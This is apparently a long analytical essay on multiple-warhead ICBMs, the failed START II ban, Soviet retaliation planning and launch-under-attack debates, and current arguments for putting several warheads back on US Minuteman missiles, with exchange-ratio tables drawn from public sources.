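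On the ordinary reading, the two governments cut the weapons that most encouraged a first strike, and the United States happened to have fewer of them. The clearest statements of this view are Bush's letter and the State Department's commentary, which both come from one of the negotiating parties, but part of it has independent support. Cameron himself accepts that the SS-18 was a legitimate target for a treaty about stability, because it was vulnerable, carried a large share of Soviet warheads and could destroy silos. Experts in the Soviet foreign ministry also thought their country depended too much on MIRVed missiles in silos, and wanted it to rely more on mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

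The Soviets had good reason to worry. American intelligence thought that as many as 650 Soviet ICBMs could survive an American first strike, but Cameron cites Russian research that put the number at about 300 in 1979, and more accurate American missiles were still to come. Replacing MIRVed missiles with mobile ones would have made the Soviet arsenal less vulnerable, whatever Reagan's advisers hoped to gain.

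Cameron's argument is convincing about American motives in START I and about the selective use of the word "stability". It is less convincing against START II, because a ban can reduce the incentive to strike first even if one side supports it for its own advantage. The larger problem with START II was that a country that had lost most of its ICBM warheads would still have faced accurate submarine missiles, with no treaty limit on missile defences after 2002.

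### The Russian objections

The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* describes how these issues looked to Russian legislators, who were asked to give up the core of Russia's nuclear force while its conventional forces were falling apart.

The most immediate difficulty was cost. Russia would lose its multiple-warhead ICBMs, and many of its other missiles would reach the end of their service lives within a decade. Critics expected its arsenal to shrink to about 1,500 warheads. To match an American force of 3,500, Russia would have to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles, which it could not afford. The United States could avoid this expense by removing warheads from its existing Minuteman III and Trident missiles.

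Each country could remove no more than four warheads from a missile, which made this worse. Russia could not turn the ten-warhead SS-24 into a single-warhead missile, because removing four left six. The United States could do so with the Minuteman III by removing two of its three warheads. The rule applied equally to both countries, but it let the United States keep most of its MIRVed ICBMs, with fewer warheads, while Russia had to scrap most of its own.

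Yeltsin's ministers replied that Russia would lose these missiles anyway, because it couldn't afford to maintain the forces that START I allowed. Under the new treaty, they argued, the United States would have to reduce its forces too. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, warned that without the treaty the Americans would keep more than 8,000 warheads. Igor Sergeyev, the defence minister and a former commander of the missile forces, also supported ratification.

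The ministers had the better argument about the old missiles, at least if they were right about how long the missiles would last. But if Russia had fallen to 1,500 warheads while the United States stayed at 3,500, the Americans could still have aimed several warheads at every Russian silo. The remedy was a lower limit on warheads for both sides, which many supporters of ratification hoped to get in a third treaty.

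Legislators also had a second main objection: they feared that the United States would build a national missile defence after Russia had given up the weapons best able to overwhelm it. The Soviet Union had tried throughout the 1980s to tie cuts in offensive missiles to limits on defences. Gorbachev dropped that condition in 1989, and the Duma now wanted to restore it.

Some members also objected to the eastward expansion of NATO, the American-led military alliance, or simply to Yeltsin. Few seem to have cared much about the treaty's details. Fewer than 50 attended when the defence and foreign ministers came to discuss it in June 1998.

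### Seven years to ratify, and two more to collapse

The American Senate approved START II on 26 January 1996. The Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II* gives the vote as 87 to 4 and NTI gives it as 84 to 7, but both are far more than the two-thirds required.

By then the deadline of 2003 was becoming unrealistic. At Helsinki in March 1997, President Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to extend it, and their foreign ministers signed a protocol that September. Both countries would have until the end of 2007 to destroy the missiles and launchers, but would have to disable them by the end of 2003, by removing the warheads or in some other agreed way. The presidents also promised to negotiate START III, with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. That limit would have let Russia match the United States without building so many new missiles.

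START II was to last only as long as START I, which was due to expire in December 2009. With the extension, the full ban would have applied for less than two years unless the two countries renewed the treaties. Clinton and Yeltsin planned to make both treaties permanent as part of START III, but the United States would not negotiate START III until the Duma had ratified START II. Many Russian critics wanted to go straight to START III.

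The Duma postponed a vote on the treaty in December 1998, after American and British air strikes on Iraq, and again in April 1999, after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. The elections of December 1999 weakened the Communist Party, which had led the opposition, and Yeltsin resigned at the end of that month. His successor, Vladimir Putin, made ratification a priority. The Duma approved the treaty on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131.

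Russia's parliament ratified START II on the condition that it would not take effect until the United States had ratified the 1997 protocol and a set of agreements on how the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty applied to newer defences. A draft of the ratification law, which the Carnegie Endowment (2000) described that April, also reserved Russia's right to withdraw if the United States left or violated the ABM Treaty. These conditions let legislators who disliked START II use it to protect the older treaty.

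The United States never met the conditions. According to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*, Congress never voted on the whole package. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, because he wanted defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

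Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the announcement more symbolic than substantive, since the treaty had never taken effect. Its one legal result was that Russia no longer accepted a signatory's duty not to undermine a treaty's purpose before it comes into force. Russia could now extend the life of its old SS-18s, which was cheaper than replacing them.

### The 2002 treaty leaves out the ban

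Bush and Putin had already signed a replacement, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, on 24 May 2002. It limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, about half the START II ceiling. It did not mention MIRVs and let each country arrange its forces as it liked.

Russia's negotiators had tried to prevent uploading. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, they reportedly wanted to count each missile as carrying the most warheads it could hold. A country could then reduce its total only by destroying missiles, which would leave no missiles to carry the stored warheads. The Americans refused because they wanted to keep the missiles and be able to return warheads to them if relations worsened. By the Russian method, the American total would have been nearly 4,000 warheads.

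In 1992 the elder Bush had called MIRVed ICBMs the most destabilizing strategic weapons. Ten years later, his son's State Department spokesman said that the president was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads. One explanation, based on Cameron's argument, is that Washington had cared about Soviet missiles mainly while the Soviet Union was a serious competitor. But it is also reasonable to worry less about the other side's incentives to strike first when war seems remote. Missiles last for decades, though, and can outlast good relations. Washington gave up the ban when it seemed unnecessary, and a later government would have found it much harder to negotiate one during a period of hostility.

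By 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service, Russia had fewer than 150 MIRVed ICBMs and around 200 with single warheads. Its land-based force had shrunk without START II, as Yeltsin's ministers had predicted, but Russia had kept some of the missiles the treaty would have banned.

### The United States removes its own

The United States still carried out its side of the treaty. It retired the last MX in 2005. In 2010 the Obama administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a policy statement, announced that every deployed Minuteman III would carry one warhead. The review repeated the earlier argument that both sides would have less incentive to strike first if they had less to gain from attacking each silo. The air force removed the last of the extra warheads in 2014.

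Russia made no matching promise. In the same year as the review, it began deploying the Yars, a mobile missile with several warheads. The American decision still made American silos poorer targets, according to the exchange-ratio argument. The United States also gave up little. It was reducing its total warheads under New START, signed that April, and every warhead it took off an ICBM left room under the treaty's limit for another on a submarine, where it would be harder to destroy.

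The administration also kept the means to reverse it. The PIR Center (2021), a Russian research institute, notes that the 2010 plan provided for up to 420 single-warhead Minuteman IIIs, with hundreds of additional warheads ready to be loaded quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that all 400 deployed American ICBMs now carry one warhead and that about half of them could carry three. Returning two warheads to each of those would add about 400. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia said that it would respect the treaty's main limits as long as the United States did (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but that is a political promise that either government can abandon.

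## Whether multiple warheads can serve a side that waits to be attacked

Russia kept MIRVed missiles in silos after the United States had taken the extra warheads off its own. The usual argument is that this was dangerous because an attacker could destroy as many as ten warheads by hitting a single silo. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, thinks people who make this argument misunderstand what the missiles were for. A government that plans to retaliate, and expects to lose most of its missiles first, wants as many warheads as possible on the few that survive. For such a government, he argues, MIRVed missiles in silos are a sensible choice and may even make a crisis safer.

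### Four warheads or forty

Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo. On average, four missiles survive. The owner can retaliate with four warheads if each missile carries one, or 40 if each carries ten.

The averages understate the difference. Suppose the owner believes that being able to hit ten places is enough to deter an attack. With ten-warhead missiles, only one has to survive, and the chance of that is about 98 percent. With single-warhead missiles, ten have to survive, and the chance is less than 1 percent.

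In the earlier duels, each side had 1,000 warheads, and the number of missiles carrying them varied. Podvig instead keeps the number of missiles constant and varies the number of warheads.

| Force under attack | Warheads used against it | Warheads it has left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with one warhead each | 200 | 4 |
| 100 missiles with ten warheads each | 200 | 40 |
| 1,000 missiles with one warhead each | 200 | 840 |
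| 1,000 missiles with one warhead each | 1,000 | 200 |

Both comparisons are correct. A government that has 100 silos and can't get more will retaliate with ten times as many warheads if it puts ten on each missile instead of one. But if it has 1,000 warheads and can choose how many silos to build, it will have more warheads left to retaliate with if it spreads them across more silos.

The Soviet Union of the 1970s was closer to the first position. The 1972 agreement had barred it from building new silos, and Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reports that the cost of converting old ones was apparently the main limit on MIRVed deployments. Before SALT II limited warheads per missile, Soviet designers considered putting 38 warheads on the SS-18 and 18 on the SS-19. Under a treaty like START II, which limits total warheads, the equal-warheads comparison is the right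 one, although a country must still be able to afford the extra missiles.

Podvig's comparison also assumes that the attacker sends the same number of warheads in both cases. But putting ten warheads in each silo raises the exchange ratio from 0.48 to 4.8, which gives the attacker a reason to send more. Three attacking warheads per silo would leave the owner with about eight warheads on average. Four per silo would leave fewer than two, compared with the four that would survive the lighter attack if each missile carried only one. Fratricide and shared aiming errors would make the heavier attacks less effective than this, so the owner would probably still keep more warheads than with single-warhead missiles, but the attacker would have far more to gain from striking.

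### The Soviet decision of 1969

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBMs in silos too weak to survive an attack, so the missiles were of little use unless it fired first. Soviet officials called the argument over what to do the "small civil war". According to Podvig, the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to keep large numbers of cheap missiles and the option of pre-emption, which means firing first when the enemy seems about to attack. His opponents, including Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the main missile research institute, wanted stronger silos and a strategy of retaliation. A commission under Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, sided with the opponents, and the Defence Council, the country's top military body, confirmed the choice in July 1969. That decision led to the MIRVed missiles of the 1970s.

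Several features of the programme fit a plan to retaliate. Podvig found that the new missiles could be launched within about three minutes of an attack on their silos. From 1977 the Soviet Union used underground nuclear tests to see how well missiles and warheads withstood radiation. The electronics were the weak point, and engineers redesigned the guidance systems at great expense. In 1980, after flight tests, the government shelved a guided warhead that would have made the missiles much more accurate. Podvig thinks a government that wanted to destroy American silos would hardly have done this.

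He has a good point about the guided warhead, but the government revived the project in 1984. The stronger silos and electronics are more ambiguous, since a country that struck first would also want its remaining missiles to survive the reply.

The result did give Moscow more to retaliate with. By 1979 it had nearly 500 MIRVed missiles carrying over 3,000 warheads, and Podvig calculates that more than 200 of the missiles could have survived an American first strike. If these carried the average number of warheads, Moscow would have had over 1,200 left, compared with about 200 if each missile had carried one.

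The Russian specialists Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin read the same programme differently in their chapter of the Stimson Center volume on MIRVs. They describe secret plans for both a first strike and a retaliatory one, and say that the MIRVed missiles increased the force's capacity for a first strike but reduced its survivability. Soviet military experts had already realised that a missile with fewer warheads made a less attractive target, so they preferred the SS-17, which carried four, to the SS-19, which carried six. The leadership wanted as many warheads as possible and approved both missiles.

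Around the end of the Cold War, American researchers interviewed many of the surviving Soviet officials. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises the results. Pre-emption was never official doctrine, but it remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. The decision of 1969 most likely made retaliation the main plan without ruling out pre-emption. This is still very different from the American belief that Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

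### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s, many American analysts expected that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing only 210 of its own 1,400. The United States would not have new missiles to counter this threat until the mid to late 1980s. The years in between became known as the "window of vulnerability", and fear of them helped win support for the MX and the Trident II.

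The forecast depended on how accurate Soviet missiles were. In 1974 American intelligence put the CEP of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles at about 470 metres. It later lowered that estimate to about 400 after Team B, an outside panel of hawkish experts, challenged it. Soviet records give 650 to 700 metres. For the improved versions that entered service in 1979, the Americans estimated 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners used 350 to 400.

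The table below applies the accuracy formula to SS-19 warheads of 400 kilotons, the yield given in the Soviet records. Bunn and Tsipis's lethal distance is scaled down to 270 metres for that yield. The table also uses Podvig's assumptions that 85 percent of missiles work and that there is no fratricide. Each silo receives two warheads from different missiles.

| SS-19 version | CEP | Minuteman silos destroyed |
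|---|---|---|
| First version, Soviet figure | 650 m | 18% |
| Improved version, Soviet figures | 350–400 m | 41–49% |
| Improved version, American estimates | 220–280 m | 64–80% |

The first row agrees with Podvig's claim that the Soviet Union could threaten only about 20 percent of Minuteman silos in the 1970s. The last row is close to a 1981 American intelligence estimate, which put the figure at 75 to 80 percent if the attack went well. Podvig used a more detailed model of blast and the actual mix of Soviet missiles, and found that the Soviet Union barely reached that level in 1991.

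His figures could be wrong in either direction. The test flights were shorter than wartime flights would have been, so the missiles may have been less accurate than the tests suggest. The Soviet records also give a "maximum error", which he had to divide by 2.3 to get the CEP. But he notes that simple models like his tend to underestimate what an attack could destroy. In 1985, US intelligence raised its estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390, a correction that supports him.

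The Soviet figures lead to much the same conclusion about MIRVs as Bunn and Tsipis's. Two thousand of the improved SS-19 warheads would have destroyed only about 860 to 1,030 of the 2,100 warheads on Minuteman. If the same silos had held ten-warhead MX missiles, the attack would have destroyed more than two warheads for each one used. Podvig's data therefore weaken the case that Minuteman was in danger much more than they weaken the case against putting ten warheads in a silo.

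The Soviet silos were in more danger than the American ones. American intelligence thought Soviet silos could withstand at least 5,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, but in 1985 fewer than a third could withstand 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150.

### Where the figures come from

Most of this evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, which the Hoover Institution in California acquired in 2002. According to *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007), Kataev designed missiles in Dnepropetrovsk until 1974 and then worked in the Communist Party Central Committee department that supervised the defence industry. He filled notebooks with technical data and test results, and kept copies of official documents.

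Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009) quotes the journalist David Hoffman, who arranged for half of the collection to leave Russia. Hoffman thought it might be as important as the best-known papers smuggled out by Soviet intelligence officers, but warned that it was neither comprehensive nor systematic and that some documents were fragments or drafts.

The papers are good evidence about accuracy. Kataev recorded the figures for his own work, not to reassure foreigners, and he had little reason to make Soviet missiles look worse than they were. The papers are weaker evidence about intentions, partly because a technical archive can show what a missile was able to hit without showing where it was aimed. Kataev also joined the Central Committee staff five years after the 1969 decision, so Podvig's account of the debate relies on later histories and his interviews with former officials.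 Mozzhorin, who had been on the winning side, helped write one of those histories.

### Launching before the silos are hit

By the early 1980s American missiles were becoming accurate enough that Soviet planners could no longer count on many silos surviving, so they turned to launch under attack. If a fraction s of the missiles leave their silos before the attacking warheads arrive, the exchange ratio in the example above falls from 4.8 to 4.8 × (1 − s). It drops below 1 once about 79 percent escape. If 80 of the 100 missiles escape, the attacker uses 200 warheads to destroy about 192, and the owner can retaliate with about 808.

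A policy of launching quickly can therefore remove the attacker's gain without any limit on MIRVs. Americans made the same case for their own missiles. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* explains that Moscow would not want to waste warheads on silos that would be empty by the time the warheads arrived.

Much then depends on how leaders know that an attack is real. Podvig distinguishes launch on warning, in which leaders act on satellite and radar signals, from the Soviet version of launch under attack, in which they wait for nuclear explosions on their territory. An attacker can't hit hundreds of silos at once, so many missiles would still have a few minutes to launch. Waiting for explosions also means that a faulty satellite or a misread radar screen could not start a war by itself.

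In an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Varfolomei Korobushin, a Soviet general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, described a faster response. He said satellites would detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. The leaders might take ten minutes to decide. The order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and a missile needed about a minute to get ready. That leaves less than three minutes before impact, and Korobushin did not mention waiting for an explosion.

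Arbatov and Dvorkin also describe the Soviet plan as launch on warning, and say that Moscow never accepted the objection that a false alarm might start a war. Podvig replies that the Soviet Union's geography left it too little time for a true launch on warning. The disagreement matters because the plan is comparatively safe only if leaders wait for an explosion, and it is not clear that Soviet leaders would have.

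To illustrate the danger with invented numbers, suppose that in a normal year the chance of a convincing false alarm is one in 1,000 and the chance of a real surprise attack is one in 10,000. Ten out of eleven convincing alarms will then be false. In a crisis a real attack becomes more likely, which gives leaders better reason to believe an alarm but also makes them readier to believe a false one.

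The same doubts arose in Washington. In 1979 William Odom, an army officer on the White House national security staff, objected to a new option in the American war plan for launching Minuteman missiles under attack. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack, and that the Minuteman missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" because the Soviet missiles would already have left. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* objects more broadly that the policy does not make retaliation any more certain, since the United States will retaliate against a real attack whether or not it launches early.

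That objection is strong for the United States, which has submarines to retaliate with. It is weaker for a country that depends on its silos, because waiting might reduce its retaliation from about 808 warheads to about 40, as in the example. Such a country has the most reason to launch in haste. If its missiles carried one warhead each, it would lose about 77 warheads by waiting instead of about 768.

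Podvig argues that a government planning to retaliate would not feel this pressure to use its missiles or lose them, because it already expects to lose most of them. A Soviet planning note from about 1990, which Podvig (2021) found in the Kataev papers and translated, makes this hard to accept. In a launch under attack, silo missiles would cover about 70 percent of the targets assigned to the land-based missile forces. If the Soviet Union waited until the attack was over, mobile missiles would carry out 90 percent of the strike, but they could hit only about 80 targets, well short of the planners' goal of 200.

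Podvig calls the goal of 200 arbitrary, and he is probably right that the prospect of losing 80 targets would deter an American president as much as losing 200. But a Soviet leader in a crisis would have taken advice from people who thought 200 were necessary and knew they would have fewer than half that many if he waited.

The note does support Podvig's basic point about surviving missiles. He thinks the 80 targets correspond to about 50 single-warhead Topols and one train with three ten-warhead missiles. The train would have supplied 30 of the 80 warheads, but its missiles could be hidden because they moved by rail. By then the Soviet silo missiles were useful mainly if launched quickly, and the weapons that could be held until after an attack were mostly single-warhead Topols.

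### Feared capability and real capability

American officials did not have access to Kataev's notebooks in 1980. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wrote in a report quoted by *Insuring Survivability* (1980) that for planning purposes the United States "must assume" that a surprise attack could destroy its ICBMs. Some caution was reasonable because a mistake could have been disastrous. But planning for the worst also led the United States to build accurate missiles that threatened Soviet silos, which gave Moscow a stronger reason to launch quickly.

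A limit of one warhead per missile would have made the mistake matter less, because it keeps the exchange ratio from exceeding 1 however accurate the attacker is. The other side can tell from flight tests roughly how many warheads a missile carries, but it has to infer the missile's accuracy.

Soviet missiles eventually became as accurate as the Americans had feared. In 1988 the Soviet Union began deploying a new SS-18 and a silo version of the SS-24, both with a CEP of about 220 metres. By the calculation used in the table, two of the new SS-18's 800-kiloton warheads would have had about a 90 percent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo. By 1990 there were 114 of these missiles in silos, with 1,140 warheads, still too few to aim two at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. An American estimate from the mid-1980s, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, had correctly predicted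 this improvement. Podvig's data therefore show that the threat came about a decade late, and by then the Soviet Union was close to collapse.

Each side also judged the other's intentions from its missiles. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that American silos were less protected than Soviet ones, and that he and his colleagues had assumed this was because the missiles were meant for a first strike. Burr and Savranskaya report that nearly all the Soviet officials interviewed believed the United States was preparing to strike first. The Americans had concluded the same about the Soviets from the size of the SS-18.

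Even if Podvig is right about Soviet plans, a force built to retaliate could still have frightened the other side into striking first. Arbatov and Dvorkin say that nobody in Moscow's high command discussed this danger, and that suggesting it would have been "heretical". Official opinion changed only at the end of the Cold War. In June 1990 Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush agreed on a definition of strategic stability that, as Dvorkin notes, called for fewer warheads on each missile.

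### Whether submarines made the question marginal

A Soviet attack on the American silos could never have disarmed the United States while its submarines were at sea. According to the Stimson Center volume, a 1977 study for President Carter concluded that such an attack would leave Moscow worse off in the ratio of remaining missiles and warheads. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the United States could still destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy after losing its ICBMs. A leader deciding whether to start a war would probably have cared much more about that damage than about the exchange ratio at the silos.

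If submarines make the danger of MIRVed silo missiles marginal, they also make the benefit marginal, because the United States had submarines at sea and did not need ten warheads on each surviving silo missile to retaliate.

The Soviet position was different. Soviet officials told the interviewers that their country kept building heavy land-based missiles because they were cheaper and its geography made submarines difficult to deploy. It also had most of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, so losing the silos would have destroyed a much larger share of its arsenal. Podvig's argument applies best to a country like this, with few submarines at sea and no way to add silos. But for the same reason, its leaders would have been under the greatest pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

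## The case for putting several warheads back on silo missiles

The United States has never depended on its silos as heavily as the Soviet Union did. Americans who now support multiple warheads want more warheads to aim at Russian and Chinese missiles, and their case has little to do with retaliation.

No treaty now prevents the United States or Russia from putting more warheads on its silo missiles. New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had also let each side's inspectors choose a missile and count its warheads. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the expiry then ended any legal duty to resume them. The Federation of American Scientists expects mutual distrust and worst-case planning to follow, since both countries could add warheads to many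 of their missiles.

Two research institutes in Washington have published arguments for putting several warheads back on silo missiles. *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends deploying Minuteman III with several warheads until new weapons are ready. In *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Balzer (2026) writes that the Trump administration "would be right to upload warheads".

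### The missiles other countries have

Russia has by far the most MIRVed ICBMs. The figures below are estimates from the table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), part of the Federation of American Scientists' Nuclear Notebook series.

| Russian ICBM | Launchers | Warheads on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18, in silos | 40 | 10 | 400 |
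| Yars, mobile | 180 | 3 | 540 |
| Yars, in silos | 24 | 3 | 72 |
| Single-warhead missiles, in silos | 62 | 1 | 62 |
| Single-warhead missiles, mobile | 18 | 1 | 18 |

Multiple-warhead missiles carry 1,012 of Russia's 1,092 ICBM warheads. The 40 SS-18s, the kind of missile START II would have destroyed, still carry more than a third of the total. Their replacement, the ten-warhead Sarmat, was not yet in service when the table appeared.

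Some of China's large, silo-based DF-5 missiles carry several warheads each, and outside analysts usually estimate that its newer DF-41 carries up to three. China has also built about 320 silos in three new fields since around 2020, though it is unclear how many hold missiles. India first flight-tested its Agni-5 with several warheads in March 2024. The Agni-5 travels by road, so it is not a fixed target like a silo.

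### Two opponents instead of one

CSIS argues that the ability to limit damage makes American promises to defend allies more believable, because an enemy would know that the United States could reduce its own losses in a nuclear war. Limiting damage becomes harder as China's force grows. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* reports that China's ICBM force grew by 88 percent while New START was in force, and the American one shrank by 11 percent.

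The institute counts about 460 Chinese ICBMs and 560 Russian ones, against roughly 1,419 deployed American warheads, or about 1.4 warheads per missile. Aiming two warheads at each missile would take 2,040, and the United States also has other targets, such as naval bases, command centres and North Korea's nuclear forces.

This count overstates the shortage because the 560 Russian missiles include some that are not deployed. An attacker has to hit launchers, and Russia has 324 with nuclear-armed ICBMs. Aiming two warheads at each of those launchers and at each Chinese missile would take about 1,570 warheads.

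The larger difficulty is that 198 of the Russian launchers are mobile, and putting a second or third warhead on each Minuteman would not help the United States find them. Russia has only 126 silos. China has 320 new silos and a few dozen older ones, so the United States would need about 1,000 warheads to aim two at every silo in both countries. It already has more than that, although it could not use all of them at once.

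A few hundred more warheads would mostly let the United States cover additional targets. They would not bring it close to disarming Russia. Even if every Russian silo were destroyed, Russia would still have 558 warheads on mobile ICBMs and more on submarines. An American president would have to weigh retaliation from those warheads whether each Minuteman carried one warhead or three, so adding warheads seems unlikely to make an American promise to an ally much more believable.

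The stability objection is that an opponent who sees more warheads aimed at its silos will plan to launch sooner or build more missiles. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is developing the ability to launch on warning. CSIS answers a narrower objection, that MIRVed American missiles would tempt an enemy to attack them. It accepts this risk but says it must be weighed against the danger of falling behind, which could make allies and enemies doubt American resolve. That comparison is fair, but it leaves out how the added warheads would affect when Russia and China would fire.

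### Missile defences

CSIS also points to new missile defences, which would have more targets to intercept if each missile carried more warheads. At a parade in 2025, China displayed the HQ-29, which CSIS describes as China's first operational system able to intercept long-range missiles in the middle of their flight. Chinese naval officers have studied putting similar interceptors on ships. Russia has long had a missile defence around Moscow and plans to improve another system.

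This was one of the original reasons for MIRVs, and it is still sound, though limited. A parade does not show how many interceptors China has or how well they work, and Moscow's defences do not cover most of Russia's silos.

The argument is also weaker for retaliation than for a first strike. Suppose Russia aims two warheads at each of the 400 American silos that hold missiles, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo. About 16 missiles would survive. They would carry 16 warheads at one each, or 32 at an average of two each. A single American submarine carries about 84 at the present average load. Extra warheads in silos would therefore add very little to what American submarines can already do to penetrate a defence in retaliation.

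The extra warheads would be more useful if the United States launched the missiles before the attack arrived. But relying on an early launch would bring back the pressure to decide quickly, which the 2010 removal of the extra warheads was meant to reduce.

### What reloading would cost

Supporters describe reloading as cheap and quick. CSIS cites a figure of about $100 million from the Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020). This is the one-time cost to the Pentagon, in 2020 dollars, of raising the whole strategic force, including but not limited to Minuteman, to 3,000 warheads or more by loading existing missiles and bombers more heavily. The budget office based it on what the Pentagon had reported spending to remove warheads under New START, so it assumed that adding warheads costs about the same as removing them.

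The estimate leaves out the cost of any new warheads, which the Department of Energy would have to make. The budget office thought few, if any, forces of 3,000 warheads could be assembled without new ones. It estimated that each new warhead would cost roughly $15 million to $20 million if it needed a new plutonium core.

Reloading only Minuteman would probably avoid that expense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Visually Comparing Sentinel and Minuteman III ICBM* (2026) reports that only part of the force can carry three warheads, because the other missiles have fittings for a larger reentry vehicle. The 400 deployed missiles can therefore carry at most 800 warheads, not the 1,200 that the budget office assumed. The budget office cites a public estimate that the United States has 800 ICBM warheads in all, including those in storage. If that is still right, there are just enough to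 fill the missiles. Some of the stored warheads would first need parts replaced, such as their tritium, a gas that decays.

The budget office does not seem to have updated its 2020 estimate. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with the $946 billion that the office expects American nuclear forces to cost between 2025 and 2034, according to the Arms Control Association. The premise that reloading is cheap is therefore well supported.

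The Congressional Budget Office thought that loading the whole force could take a few years, given enough warheads. That is much faster than building new missiles or submarines, which the office did not expect before the late 2030s. Crews can arm bombers within hours or days, but loading submarines fully takes months, and ICBMs take longest because crews must work on them one silo at a time. A sudden reloading of all the silos during a crisis is therefore unlikely, which weakens one of the objections to keeping spare warheads. But reloading has to begin long before anyone knows whether a crisis is coming, and the missiles would then be more valuable targets for years. Missiles carrying more warheads also have a shorter range, so the air force might have to give some of them different targets.

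Two other quick options would keep each silo to no more than one warhead. One is to refill the 50 empty Minuteman silos that the United States kept in working order, which the budget office considered the most straightforward way to add missiles. That would add only 50 warheads, would use up missiles kept for testing, and might interfere with building new silos.

The United States could add more than twice as many warheads to its submarine missiles as to its Minuteman missiles. The budget office's figures imply about 240 deployed Trident missiles carrying an average of 4.2 warheads each, and each missile can carry eight. Filling them would add about 900 warheads, and the public estimate of 1,920 submarine warheads suggests that enough exist. The submarines would have to patrol closer to their targets, and each would be a greater loss if an enemy found it. CSIS says that delays to new weapons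 leave the United States with few ways to expand its deployed force other than adding warheads to Minuteman, but it does not discuss adding them to Trident. Anyone who wants more warheads soon and accepts the argument about target value should prefer to put them on submarines at sea.

### Whether 400 silos are too many to attack

Supporters of reloading can also argue that the value of each silo as a target hardly matters when a country has 400 widely separated silos. An enemy would need about 800 warheads to attack them all, however many warheads each missile carries. The Congressional Budget Office similarly says that the large number of silos raises the threshold for a disarming first strike.

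The exchange ratio is one way to check this. The table assumes that the attacker targets all 400 silos and that each attacking warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying its silo.

| Load on the 400 missiles | Warheads in silos | Ratio with one attacking warhead per silo | Ratio with two | Warheads destroyed by two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on each, as now | 400 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 384 |
| Three on half, one on the rest | 800 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 768 |
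| Three on each | 1,200 | 2.4 | 1.44 | 1,152 |

The claim is right about how many warheads the attacker would use, which is the same in every row, but wrong about how many it would destroy. At present an attacker uses more warheads than it destroys, however it arranges the attack. If half the missiles carried three warheads, an attack with two warheads per silo would destroy about as many as it used, and an attack with one per silo would destroy considerably more. An attacker who knew which 200 silos held the three-warhead missiles could aim only at those, using 400 warheads to destroy 576, or 1.44 for each one used.

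A kill probability of 0.8 may be too high for Russia's warheads. Most of its ICBM warheads are on the Yars, and the Notebook's table lists the yield of each as perhaps 100 kilotons. If we scale Bunn and Tsipis's lethal distance down to that yield, such a warhead would destroy a Minuteman silo from about 170 metres away. It would need a CEP of about 110 metres to reach 0.8, even if every missile worked. But an attacker who sends one warhead to each three-warhead missile destroys more warheads than it uses, on average, whenever the kill probability is above one third, so the change in the ratio does not depend on excellent accuracy.

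Russia could make such an attack, but aiming two warheads at each of the 400 loaded silos would use 800 of its 1,092 ICBM warheads. It would need 900 if it could not tell which 50 silos were empty and had to hit those too. The attack would also leave American submarines at sea unharmed. A Russian leader thinking calmly would have no good reason to attempt this, even if half the silos held three warheads each.

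Reloading would make more difference to an American president who believed an attack was on its way. Silo missiles now carry about 28 percent of deployed American warheads, based on CSIS's total. With 400 more warheads, they would carry about 44 percent. The president would stand to lose twice as many warheads by waiting. Advisers who wanted to launch at once would therefore have a stronger argument.

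Anyone who thinks no president would launch on warning can therefore regard the added risk as small. But the United States would still be taking that risk for warheads it could put on submarines instead.

### Minuteman tests and the new missile

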